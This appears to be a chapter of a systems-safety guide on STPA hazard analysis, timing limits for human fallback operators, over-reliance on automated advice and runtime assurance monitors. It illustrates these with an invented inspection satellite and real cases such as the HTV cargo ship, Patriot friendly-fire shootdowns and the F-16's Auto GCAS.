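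Fleming and Leveson tried this on a US plan for air traffic in which each aircraft would follow an agreed path in space and time from gate to gate. The ConOps gave air traffic controllers the job of keeping aircraft apart, as they do now, and of keeping each aircraft on its agreed path. Both jobs are reasonable, and a controller can usually do both. But if one aircraft has left its path and another has strayed onto it, ordering the first to return would fail to keep the two apart. The analysis led to a rule that separation takes priority in the procedures, the software and the controller's display, where the separation alert has to be more prominent than the path alert.

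The same document let both air traffic controllers and airline dispatchers negotiate an aircraft's path, so a crew could receive two conflicting approved paths. Fleming and Leveson suggested that dispatchers stop negotiating once a flight is active. Nobody had built anything yet, so this change would have taken almost no work.

For comparison, STECA's inventors quote a conventional early hazard analysis of the same plan, which gave "Human error" as the cause of one hazard and proposed extensive testing for software errors. STECA clearly produced more useful answers in these examples, but its inventors chose them, and they give no count to support their claim that it finds many more types of scenario. In *Deriving safety constraints for integration of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Urano has since applied the method to drones in civil airspace.

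A STECA reader would also find an ambiguity in the inspection satellite's rules. Either the software or a controller may order a retreat or a hold, and neither may cancel the other's retreat order. If a controller sees the satellite backing away and orders it to hold to save fuel, it is unclear under the rules whether her order cancels the retreat, and the software's developers would have to guess.

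### Exchanges between a person and a machine

STPA analysts ask whether feedback is wrong, late or missing. When the feedback is the output of a machine-learning model, it can be wrong in several ways that need different remedies. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, December 2025) presents a method for distinguishing them.

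The analyst draws the observe-orient-decide-act loops of the person and the machine side by side and marks every arrow that crosses from one to the other. For each crossing, the analyst picks the relevant failures from a general list and rewrites them in terms of the actual job, then traces each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The list for the machine's output has six properties. The examples below are invented. They concern software that reports to a controller whether the inspection satellite's target is steady enough to approach.

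| Property | What the analyst asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the answer acceptable? | The software calls one tumbling target in fifty steady |
| Bias | Do the bad answers follow a pattern? | Most of the mistakes concern dark-coloured targets |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same answer? | The same pictures give "steady" on Monday and "tumbling" on Tuesday |
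| Stability | Can a small change in the input change the answer a lot? | One extra picture reverses the answer |
| Uncertainty | Does the software allow for doubtful inputs and report its own doubt? | It reports "steady" without mentioning that the pictures were blurred |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gently near the edge of the operating envelope? | It works in ordinary light and gives nonsense in glare |

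A second list sorts what people do with the output into use, misuse, abuse and disuse. The analyst asks whether people are using the output as the designer intended.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an AI system that advises air traffic controllers where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. They took the subject from a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the controller can't make sense of the AI's recommendation in time. Tracing backwards, the analysts find two possible causes, which are data from the edge of the operating envelope and a recommended landing order that keeps changing with small changes in the input. Tracing forwards, they find that the controller may learn to ignore the system (disuse) or may follow advice she doesn't understand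 (misuse), much as US Patriot crews in 2003 relied on their system's misidentification of friendly aircraft.

One fault can therefore cause both disuse and misuse. Training controllers to trust the system would reduce disuse but probably increase misuse, so it makes more sense to fix the recommendation.

The air traffic system is invented, and the example illustrates the method without testing it. Nobody has shown that analysts who use the lists find more problems than analysts who don't. Larwood and colleagues say their lists are incomplete and that the method doesn't replace established safety analysis. The most practical contribution is probably the table of six properties, which a team can add to an STPA wherever a person receives output from a learned model.

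### Missile defence and the "fire enable" command

The US Missile Defense Agency used a version of STPA in the mid-2000s to assess the country's ballistic missile defence system. Separate programmes had developed the system's radars, ships, command centres and interceptors, and each programme had done its own safety work. The agency wanted to know what new dangers came from connecting these parts.

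Pereira and colleagues illustrate the analysis with a fictional interceptor system. One hazard is an inadvertent launch, and one command is "fire enable", which allows a launch station to accept launch orders. If the command is missing or late, no interceptor launches by accident, although the defence may fail. If the command is sent wrongly or too early, the station is ready to launch when it shouldn't be. If it arrives out of order with "fire disable", the station may stay ready. Stopping too soon doesn't apply, because the command is a single message.

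The analysts then found two reasons why the fire-control computer might wrongly send the command. The computer sends it when an operator enters "weapons free" and the system has at least one active track, meaning an object it is following. Operators choose what makes a track inactive, such as a period without radar contact or a confirmed intercept. If an operator deselects every option, old tracks stay active forever, and an accidental "weapons free" would then enable firing with nothing in the sky.

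The other cause involves tests in which crews sometimes connect the launch station to simulated interceptors. When they switch back to real ones, the fire-control computer takes a moment to register the change, and during that time a command meant for the simulator could reach live missiles. All the equipment works correctly in both cases.

Pereira and colleagues say that the real assessment gave managers a sound basis for deciding which risks to accept, but they don't say how many hazards it found or how long it took. In slides hosted by the Norwegian university NTNU, Kim says that two people working for three months found so many flaws that the agency delayed deployment by six months to fix them. Kim credits the 2006 paper, which contains none of these numbers. The numbers may be right, but they are too poorly sourced to use in planning a budget.

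### Ninety-nine seconds beside the space station

Better evidence comes from Japan's HTV, an uncrewed cargo ship that first flew to the International Space Station in 2009. It approached the station by itself and stopped 10 metres below. The crew then switched off its thrusters and caught it with a robotic arm. With the thrusters on, the ship would have treated the arm's touch as a disturbance and pushed back.

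For a short time, a spacecraft floated freely beside an inhabited station. The flight rules gave the crew 99 seconds to catch it, after which they had to reactivate it. The crew had a panel with buttons that included "hold", "retreat" and "abort", and ground stations in Japan and the United States could talk to them.

The first published study, *Modeling and Hazard Analysis Using STPA* by Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, examined the commands around the capture and found eight kinds of hazardous behaviour. It fully analysed one of these, in which the ship drifts out of the area where the arm can catch it and nobody reactivates the ship in time. It compared the causes it found with those in the fault tree from the ship's original safety work.

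| | Causes in the published lists | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both methods | 5 | A component fails on the ship or the station, the reactivation command goes missing, the arm bumps the ship |
| Found only by STPA | 9 | The command arrives late, a frozen screen shows the ship still in place, the ground gives advice based on old data |
| Found only by the fault tree | 0 | |

The difference between fourteen causes and five is large, but it covers only one of eight hazardous behaviours, and the totals depend on how the researchers grouped the causes. For instance, the fault tree included a missing command but not a delayed one, and another team might have counted the two as one cause. NASA and the Japanese space agency had also jointly studied the operation's hazards and written flight rules based on the results, so comparing against the fault tree alone makes the older process look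 weaker than it was.

The study is also inconsistent about whether the spacecraft's design and operation already dealt with the extra causes. Its discussion says they did, but its conclusion says that someone still needs to confirm this. The study shows that STPA can produce a fuller list of causes, but not that it made the HTV safer.

A later paper, *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, 2014), reports the same pattern, with STPA finding everything in the fault tree and more. The Japanese engineers evidently found STPA useful, since *Comprehensive Safety Design for Time-critical HTV-X Automated Docking Operations* (Tsujita, Kozawa and colleagues, 2023) adopts it for docking trials with the HTV's successor and extends it to handle several controllers at once.

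### Comparisons by other people, and the cost

Leveson and Thomas say that in all the comparisons made, STPA found every cause that older methods found, found many more, and took much less time and money. They also mention cases in which analysts didn't know that the system they were studying had already had an accident, and only STPA revealed the cause. This is a much better test, because the findings can be checked against the cause of a real accident, which the analysts can't adjust. Unfortunately, the handbook doesn't describe these cases.

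Researchers elsewhere have reported more mixed results. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner of the University of Stuttgart had 21 students apply failure-mode tables, fault trees and STPA to three systems. STPA led to a wider range of software safety requirements, but it took beginners longer. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues later applied STPA and a failure-mode analysis to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results from both. These studies are small too, and students may not work like experienced engineers, but the findings make it hard to believe that STPA always gives better results with less effort.

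The amount of work depends heavily on how much detail the analysts want. In a chapter of *STPA Primer*, Thomas works through the command to open the doors of an underground train. He considers whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether there is an emergency, and whether someone is in the doorway. These four yes-or-no conditions give 16 combinations, which he reduces to six because some conditions don't matter in some cases. When he replaces the conditions with readings from individual sensors, he gets a table with ten columns, which has 1,024 combinations even if each column has only two values. Thomas admits that this approach can be time-consuming and suggests that software generate the larger tables.

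Judgement remains a weak point however large the table is. According to *FSTPA-I*, which describes an automated version of STPA, an earlier attempt to formalise the method still left engineers to decide which conditions were hazardous, so the results could be ambiguous. The automated version found the same hazards as manual analyses in many published examples. But somebody still has to describe the system and its constraints to the program, and any error in that description will carry into the results uncorrected.

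Comparing methods cannot reveal the unhappy paths that all of them missed, because nobody has a complete list to check against. A project that has the resources for both should probably use STPA for commands and beliefs, and a failure-mode table for hardware such as valves and batteries.

### "Retreat" on the inspection satellite

Working through the four kinds of unsafe control action shows that retreat, apparently the inspection satellite's safest command, carries more risk than earlier parts of the ConOps assume. Those parts treat a needless retreat as a waste of fuel and little else, yet the software retreats whenever something seems wrong.

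| Kind | What goes wrong | How it could happen with every part working | Rule to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The satellite stays although part of the target is within 30 metres | The rangefinder measures to the target's body, and a long solar panel has turned towards the satellite | Measure the 30 metres from the nearest part of the target |
| Given when it does harm | The satellite retreats into the target | It is on the far side of the target when it heads for the 1-kilometre hold point | Begin every retreat by moving directly away from the target |
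| Wrong time or order | An old permission to approach overrides the retreat | The link dropped, and the ground station stored the permission and sent it at the next contact | Ignore any permission that a controller gave before the latest retreat |
| Wrong duration | The satellite stops firing its thrusters too soon and drifts back | It stops at 100 metres without checking where its orbit will take it | Stop firing only when the predicted path stays clear for two orbits |

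The second row comes from a conflict between two sensible decisions. According to the assumption register, if the target moves, the satellite retreats along a path chosen beforehand. The natural choice is the way it came, back to the 1-kilometre hold point. This works when the satellite arrives at 50 metres. But the satellite then circles the target, and when it is halfway round, the target lies directly between it and the hold point. A straight-line retreat from about a fifth of the circle would pass within 30 metres of the target's centre. A team that went through the happy path one step at a time could easily miss this, because the circling and the retreat path each look fine on their own.

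The new rule for this case interferes with the one in the last row. In orbit, a single push straight up or down makes a satellite loop outwards and return to roughly the same place one orbit later. If a satellite directly above its target obeys the rule and moves straight away from the target, it may be back in 95 minutes. It needs another push, forwards or backwards along its orbit, to leave for good.

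Detection delay also matters. The software detects that the target has moved only once it is 5 metres from its predicted position. If the target drifts at 0.1 metres per second, detection takes 50 of the 200 seconds before the gap shrinks to 30 metres. At 1 metre per second, only 15 seconds are left after detection. The designers have to decide how fast a target the system should be able to escape, and the ConOps should state that speed.

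Finally, the software may order a retreat that doesn't happen. Suppose the satellite switches off its thrusters for a few seconds before each photograph to avoid shaking the camera. A retreat order during those seconds has no effect, but the software may continue as if the satellite were already moving. The order therefore has to cancel the photograph and switch the thrusters back on, and the software has to check that the distance is growing.

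### Choosing which paths to pursue

A satellite with ten commands has forty boxes to fill, and five causes for each would make two hundred scenarios, too many for any team to study to the same depth.

Analysts usually rank unhappy paths by severity and likelihood, but Leveson's distrust of likelihood estimates for new systems applies here too. STPA analysts leave likelihood out because they assume the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas have the stakeholders rank the losses at the start, and each scenario takes the rank of the loss it leads to. Pereira and colleagues would prioritise the commands that do most to keep the system out of danger. A 2023 report from VTT, a Finnish research centre, lists prioritising as an extension of STPA, separate from the basic steps.

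Ranking scenarios by loss doesn't separate them well when so many end in a collision, so the team then has to look at the remedies. *STPA Primer* advises analysts to stop refining a cause once they have found an effective remedy. For example, if every retreat begins by moving away from the target, nobody needs to list every reason the satellite might be on the far side. Easy remedies for serious losses should come first, regardless of likelihood, because debating the odds would take longer than making the change. Likelihood is more useful for ordering the harder remedies than for ruling out scenarios.

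For the inspection satellite, the far-side retreat and the stored permission rank highest because either could destroy two satellites and both need only small software changes to fix. Escaping from a target that drifts at 1 metre per second might require larger thrusters, so the mission director must decide whether to pay for them or accept the risk in writing. The team also uses the scenarios it keeps as cases for failure path testing, in which testers cause the problems on purpose.

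Needless retreats would normally come last, but the team should move them up if they happen often. A controller who has traced six retreats in a row to harmless glare may not look hard for the cause of the seventh before she lets the satellite go back in.

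## When a person can serve as the fallback

Safety plans often deal with a hazard by stating that the operator will step in. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, accept that this can work, since people have long supervised other people and simple machines. But anyone who relies on the operator has to argue, starting with some arithmetic, that she will step in reliably. Discussions of autonomous systems often skip that argument.

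### The time condition

A person can be the fallback only if the time available is longer than everything that has to happen before the danger stops growing:

*time available > time to detect + communicate + understand + decide + act*

Deciding may be the shortest of these steps. Communicating includes the minutes a warning is on a screen before anyone looks at it. Acting continues after the operator presses a button, because a ship takes time to turn and a satellite takes time to reverse its drift.

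*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) expresses this condition for autonomous ships in terms of two times. The maximum response time is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself. The operator may leave the controls only while the deadline is longer than the maximum response time. Both times are worst cases because an operator who is usually ready in time can still sometimes be too late.

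Their rough values for the response time are 20 minutes for a crew that is asleep and 1 minute for someone awake but busy with another job. The same ship's bridge might therefore be empty on a calm night and fully crewed in port. This works only if the automation can calculate when a person will have to take over and can raise the alarm early enough for them to respond. If it can't, the operator has to stay near the controls and judge for herself how long she can be away.

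Norway's maritime authority already requires the ConOps for an autonomous ship to state how people and automation divide responsibility. Adding the two times lets a regulator check that statement.

The condition is much easier to meet when the person only has to give permission. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that the damage a failing system can do depends partly on how long it runs before someone corrects it. A slow answer only delays a machine that stops and waits for approval, but a machine that carries on unless someone intervenes can do damage throughout the delay.

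### What the satellite's controller can and cannot do

The inspection satellite leaves its 100-metre hold point at 0.05 metres per second. If it fails to stop, it reaches the 30-metre limit in about 23 minutes, but the gap between contacts is 85 minutes. A controller can approve the approach, because the satellite waits until she does. She cannot be relied on to stop it in time, so the satellite has to decide for itself when to retreat.

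A target that drifts towards the circling satellite at 0.1 metres per second leaves only 200 seconds. The times below are invented. A real team would measure the real ones in simulations and use the longest.

| Step | Drift begins early in a contact | Drift begins as a contact ends |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the drift and get the warning to the controller | 55 s | 5,105 s |
| Understand it | 60 s | 60 s |
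| Decide | 20 s | 20 s |
| Send the command and start moving away | 15 s | 15 s |
| Total, with 200 s available | 150 s | 5,200 s |

The controller can save the satellite in the first case, but contacts are short. If the drift begins at a random moment, she has only about a one-in-ten chance of having enough time.

The team could slow the approach to about 13 millimetres per second, so that the satellite took 5,200 seconds to cover 70 metres and a controller had time to stop it. That would deal with a satellite that fails to stop, but not with a drifting target, because the team doesn't choose the target's speed. Relay satellites could provide continuous contact and give the controller 50 seconds to spare in the table's example. They wouldn't help if the target drifted at 1 metre per second, because the emergency would last 20 seconds.

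### A fallback that is faster than the pilot

Fighter pilots can run out of time too, even though they are in the aircraft. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a US Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the service's accident records and compared them with hours flown. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, Mapes found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

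His findings helped revive the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a 5-g climb and then hands control back. Its designers gave it three requirements in order of priority:

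1. **Do no harm.** It must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, fight and keep close formation without the system taking over.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing collisions comes last because operators often ignore or disable safety systems that bother them. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) observe this of earlier ground-warning equipment in private aircraft in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*. To avoid bothering pilots, Auto GCAS waits until the last instant, when a pilot who was flying low on purpose would already have pulled up.

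Available reaction time is the number of seconds an aircraft could continue before a recovery would come too late. The engineers use time instead of height because the same height can be ample in level flight and far too little in a steep dive. Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* describes flight tests in which the first runs left the crew at least 4 seconds. Later runs cut this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, and the sequence stopped whenever a crew became uncomfortable.

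LeClair and colleagues report that Air Force testers treat having more than 8 seconds left as routine, less than 4 as medium risk and less than 2.5 as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, the testers require a well-tested, trusted automatic recovery system. These figures are for alert test crews who know what is coming, and nobody has validated the crash probabilities attached to them. For a disoriented private pilot, LeClair and colleagues would accept a system that takes over with 4 to 10 seconds left.

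Acting late also lowers the standard the system has to meet. By the time it takes over, an average pilot might well crash, so it only has to do better than that pilot would from the same point. LeClair and colleagues apply this reasoning only to systems that step in when catastrophe is already close. They set a stricter standard for failures that create a danger where there was none, such as a false alarm that steers a safe aircraft towards a hill.

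A 2016 rescue shows how a human fallback can fail when one step is missing. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor, flying nearby, repeatedly radioed "Two recover". The instructor had detected the problem, understood it and decided what to do, and the radio was working. But the only person who could act was unconscious, with less than four seconds left. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled it upright and climbed.

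The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary says the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* gives the same numbers but refers to 2020 as in the future, so the count is probably out of date. An undated Air Force page, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. Israel is now buying the system for its F-16s, and the US Navy will install it on two types of jet, according to Aviation Week (2026).

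The inspection satellite's retreat must meet the same first requirement, since a retreat that starts on the far side of the target could cause the collision it is meant to prevent. Interference matters less because no pilot is trying to fly the satellite, so it can retreat early and waste only some fuel. But if it retreats at every glint of sunlight, the controllers will eventually loosen its limits.

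### The Patriot shootdowns

A person who has time to press a button may still be unable to judge whether to press it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, an American ground-based missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes another incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter and the fighter's pilot attacked the radar.

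Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two of the system's eleven engagements were therefore against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

In both shootdowns the computer had classified an aircraft as a missile. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot classifies an object by comparing its flight with stored criteria, and the operators see the result as an icon on a screen. A British military inquiry found that the Tornado's descent had fitted the criteria for a radar-homing missile. Those criteria were broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have.

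A second check should have caught the mistake. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers coded radio queries from friendly forces, but the Tornado's didn't answer. The British inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely reason. The Defense Science Board (2005) examined all three incidents and found that the identification systems had performed poorly. It called this "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

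The crew that shot down the Tornado had little other information. Much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery. It had about a minute to decide, which was enough time to approve a launch but hardly enough to ask another unit by relayed radio whether it could see a British jet. According to SpaceNews, the board also found that Patriot could not combine its radar data with data from other sensors.

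The crews' training didn't prepare them to doubt the icon. For 12 years the Army had trained Patriot control officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and their skill at keeping track of everything in the air had faded, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). An Army research team later concluded that the crews had done what they were trained to do. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* adds that the outcome held "no surprises" for anyone who knew the research on people and automation.

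The ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles was also very different from the one the system was built for. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that Patriots intercepted. If the computer mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would show about four false missiles and nine real ones, so almost a third of the missile icons would be friendly aircraft. A crew that treated every icon as a missile would usually be right but would still shoot down friendly aircraft.

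Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist, argued at the time that Patriot crews had no reason to fire at any aircraft while Iraq's air force was grounded, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. But a rule against firing at aircraft would not have been enough to save either aircraft, because the screen showed missiles. The crews would also have needed a reason to question the classification.

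It isn't clear that anyone approved the second shootdown. An incident database that reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) lists the F/A-18 as hit "upon approval to fire". But Scharre writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system, which was in automatic mode, then fired. If Scharre is right, the officer's order in effect authorized the launch, though he thought the decision to fire was still to come.

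In the Tornado's case, the crew approved the launch, but its approval added almost nothing to the computer's classification. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, wrote in a 2017 paper published by the think tank CNAS that an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

The Defense Science Board thought the system had too much autonomy and wanted operators more involved in choosing targets. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors during development, and argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented the malfunction. It draws on four cases, including the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The two explanations are more compatible than their advocates suggest. Developers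 and users set the broad missile criteria long before the war, and training determined whether anyone would question the result. An assumption register could have covered both with an entry stating that anything the computer classifies as a missile is a missile.

### Why supervising a machine is hard

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explained much of this. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. Those parts include watching for failures, which people do badly when almost nothing happens, and taking over when the machine fails. By then the operator's skills have faded from lack of use, but she needs more skill than before because the situation is abnormal. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in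 training, because their operators get the least practice.

Operators of nuclear and chemical plants have long had this problem, and Alexander and colleagues expect it to spread to people who supervise unmanned aircraft. Pilots and air traffic controllers largely avoid it because their work keeps them busy. Alexander and colleagues cite the psychologist James Reason, who said that specialists maliciously designing a job that human minds are bad at might have come up with something like the plant operator's.

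A machine that gives advice creates a different problem, because people may follow the advice even when it is wrong. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers to identify people in briefly shown pictures as enemies or civilians, then decide whether to kill them with a simulated drone. After answering, the volunteers heard a robot's opinion, which was random, and could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, most volunteers switched to its answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

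The volunteers weren't soldiers and had no way to learn how bad the robot's advice was, and nobody really died. Following an adviser is also sensible if it is usually right, so the experiment doesn't show that people are wrong to listen to machines. It does show that forming an opinion first, a common suggestion for keeping people's judgment independent, may not be enough.

Experience with AI seems to affect how much people rely on its advice. In another 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries classify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Armed forces that give operators only a short introductory course could therefore leave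 them at the level where they trust the machine most.

People also make bad decisions without machines. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army platoon leader recalls a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two American soldiers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he wants people to keep the decision to kill in close combat. He is less worried about autonomous weapons in the sky, where he thinks sensors can easily tell targets apart, but the Patriot friendly-fire incidents happened there.

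### Can training and better displays restore judgement?

After 2003, the Army's researchers recommended giving Patriot operators more effective control, and the Army's inquiry board wanted to reconsider how much expertise such a weapon requires. Both proposals reflect the hope that a well-trained person with a good display can exercise real judgement. Some evidence, mostly from outside the military, supports this.

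In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. They warned everyone that the software could be wrong, but only some participants saw it fail during training. Those participants checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. Seeing the failures reduced over-reliance on the software but didn't eliminate it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey were more pessimistic in a 2010 review. They found that over-reliance on automated advice affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

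Displays can help too. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested 30 flight instructors in a simulator with software that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Some saw a continuously updated estimate of the software's confidence. They were better at judging when to follow its advice and stalled the aircraft less often. A Patriot icon did not show how confident the system was, so this is the most promising result for a system of that kind. The benefit depends on the confidence estimate being accurate, and a classifier can report high confidence when it is wrong.

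Training and displays also can't substitute for each other. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* argues that "no amount of training can compensate" for displays that hide what the automation is doing. Better training may help a person understand a situation faster, but it can't speed up a radio relay or bring forward a satellite's next contact.

For the inspection satellite, the weak point is the hold point, where a controller has ten minutes or less to confirm that the target is steady while software tells her that it is. The team can give her a better chance in several ways:

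- She sees the pictures, including blurred ones, along with the software's confidence in its answer.
- She gets something that the software didn't use, such as the owner's own readings of how the target is turning. The drivers of the Perseverance rover improved an AI-planned route because they had photographs that the AI model hadn't seen.
- Some of her practice contacts include a wrong answer from the software, and the team records how often she catches it.
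- If she and the software disagree, the satellite waits.

The last rule probably helps the most, because it removes the need to decide quickly who is right. It works only because waiting at a hold point is safe. The people who shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming straight at them, so waiting looked like the most dangerous choice.

### The case for satellites that defend themselves

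Military satellites may face a similar choice. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes an early-warning satellite that detects an approaching spacecraft and has "mere seconds" to dodge or use defensive countermeasures. According to the article, a "massive light-time delay" makes human control physically impossible, so armed forces must decide in advance what the satellite may do on its own.

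The physics is wrong for the orbit in the example. A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, and a radio signal covers that distance in 0.12 seconds. The round trip takes about a quarter of a second, which is less than most people need to react to a light. The article also lists the steps that take longer: noticing the threat, working out its path and getting approval through the chain of command. Those delays are human and organisational, and an organisation can shorten them.

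The "mere seconds" also need examining, because spacecraft that share an orbit usually approach each other slowly. One that closes at 10 metres per second from 50 kilometres away takes more than 80 minutes to arrive. People have time to decide if approval takes 20 minutes, but not if it takes two hours. In that case, commanders could authorise the officer on duty in advance to order a dodge, without handing the decision to a machine.

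An attacker on a crossing path could close at a kilometre per second or more and cover the same 50 kilometres in under a minute. No chain of command is that fast, and the satellite may not be either. An engine that accelerates a large satellite at 0.1 metres per second squared, which is a generous assumption, moves it only 5 metres in ten seconds and 500 metres in a hundred. A satellite that first detects the threat with seconds to go will probably be hit whether a person or software makes the decision, so detecting threats earlier may help more than speeding up authorisation.

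The article's argument from jamming is stronger. If an enemy cuts the radio link, the time to communicate has no upper limit, so no human fallback can meet the condition. A satellite that needs permission to act is then defenceless, much as the inspection satellite would be between contacts.

This justifies letting the satellite dodge more than it justifies letting it use countermeasures, though the article treats them together. A mistaken dodge wastes fuel and may interrupt the watch for missiles. An opponent who learns what triggers it could make the satellite dodge repeatedly, so even this permission needs limits. A mistaken countermeasure could damage a harmless spacecraft and start a conflict, and it would repeat the Patriot's classification error with no crew to question it. (Military rules on when a weapon may act add their own requirements.)

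The article proposes that armed forces write thresholds for independent action into doctrine, build limits into the hardware, and keep a secure record of every decision for commanders to review. The record would help them correct a bad threshold, though it couldn't undo a manoeuvre. The article doesn't suggest specific thresholds, but the time condition provides one for dodging. Commanders can measure in exercises how long approval takes at its slowest and add the time the satellite needs to get clear. They can then let it move without permission only when the other spacecraft would arrive in less than that total time or the link is down.

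## Limits enforced during operation and what happens when they are reached

In runtime assurance, a simple, separately checked monitor can overrule a complex component during operation. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16s out of dives, is an example. There the complex component is the pilot, but it can also be software that nobody can fully test. Runtime assurance lets the writers of a ConOps set a limit that holds even when no controller is in contact with the machine. They still have to decide where the limit is and what the machine does when it reaches it.

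### Monitor, switch and backup

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, separate the job of staying safe from every other job the controller has. In the simplest arrangement, the system repeats four steps many times a minute:

1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as firing a thruster for two seconds.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would put the system a moment later.
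3. If the predicted position and speed are within a set boundary, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If they are not, a switch blocks the action and passes control to a backup controller, which is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) applies this scheme to one spacecraft approaching another, using a prediction that covers one time step.

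The monitor works the same way whatever is inside the complex controller, so engineers can replace that controller or make it far more complicated without checking the monitor again. This is the main reason to use a monitor with machine learning, where a full check of the controller is often impossible. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor increases confidence in a system, but engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller. If the monitor on an inspection satellite repeatedly triggers a retreat, the satellite stays safe but takes no pictures.

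The design also needs a rule for handing control back. In many systems the switch does this automatically once the danger has passed, but a poorly chosen rule could make control pass back and forth repeatedly at the boundary. The inspection satellite avoids this problem because only a ground controller may resume an approach.

### Why the boundary can't be the danger line

A monitor that intervenes only when the system reaches a limit acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states a system is allowed to be in from the smaller set of safe states, from which it can still avoid breaking the limit later. Their example is a car two feet from a wall, travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is allowed because it has not hit the wall, but it is not safe because the car will hit the wall in about 14 thousandths of a second, whatever the driver does.

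The necessary margin follows from what happens after the monitor's last chance to act. Suppose the system is closing on the danger line at speed *v*. Detecting the problem and switching controllers takes a time *t*, during which the system covers *v* × *t*. The backup then slows it at a rate *a*, and it covers another *v*² ÷ 2*a* before it stops. The sensor may also be wrong by a distance *e*. The boundary must therefore lie on the safe side of the danger line by at least:

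*margin = v × t + v² ÷ 2a + e*

The inspection satellite's danger line is 30 metres from the nearest part of the target. Suppose the satellite is approaching at 0.05 metres per second when the target starts drifting towards it at 0.1 metres per second, so the gap closes at 0.15 metres per second. Detecting the drift and switching takes 20 seconds, including the time to turn the thrusters back on after a photograph, and the gap shrinks by 3 metres in that time. The thrusters can reduce the satellite's speed by 0.005 metres per second every second, so the gap shrinks by another 2.25 metres before it stops closing. Adding 2 metres for sensor error gives a margin of 7.25 metres. The team rounds the resulting 37.25 metres up and sets the monitor to act at 38 metres.

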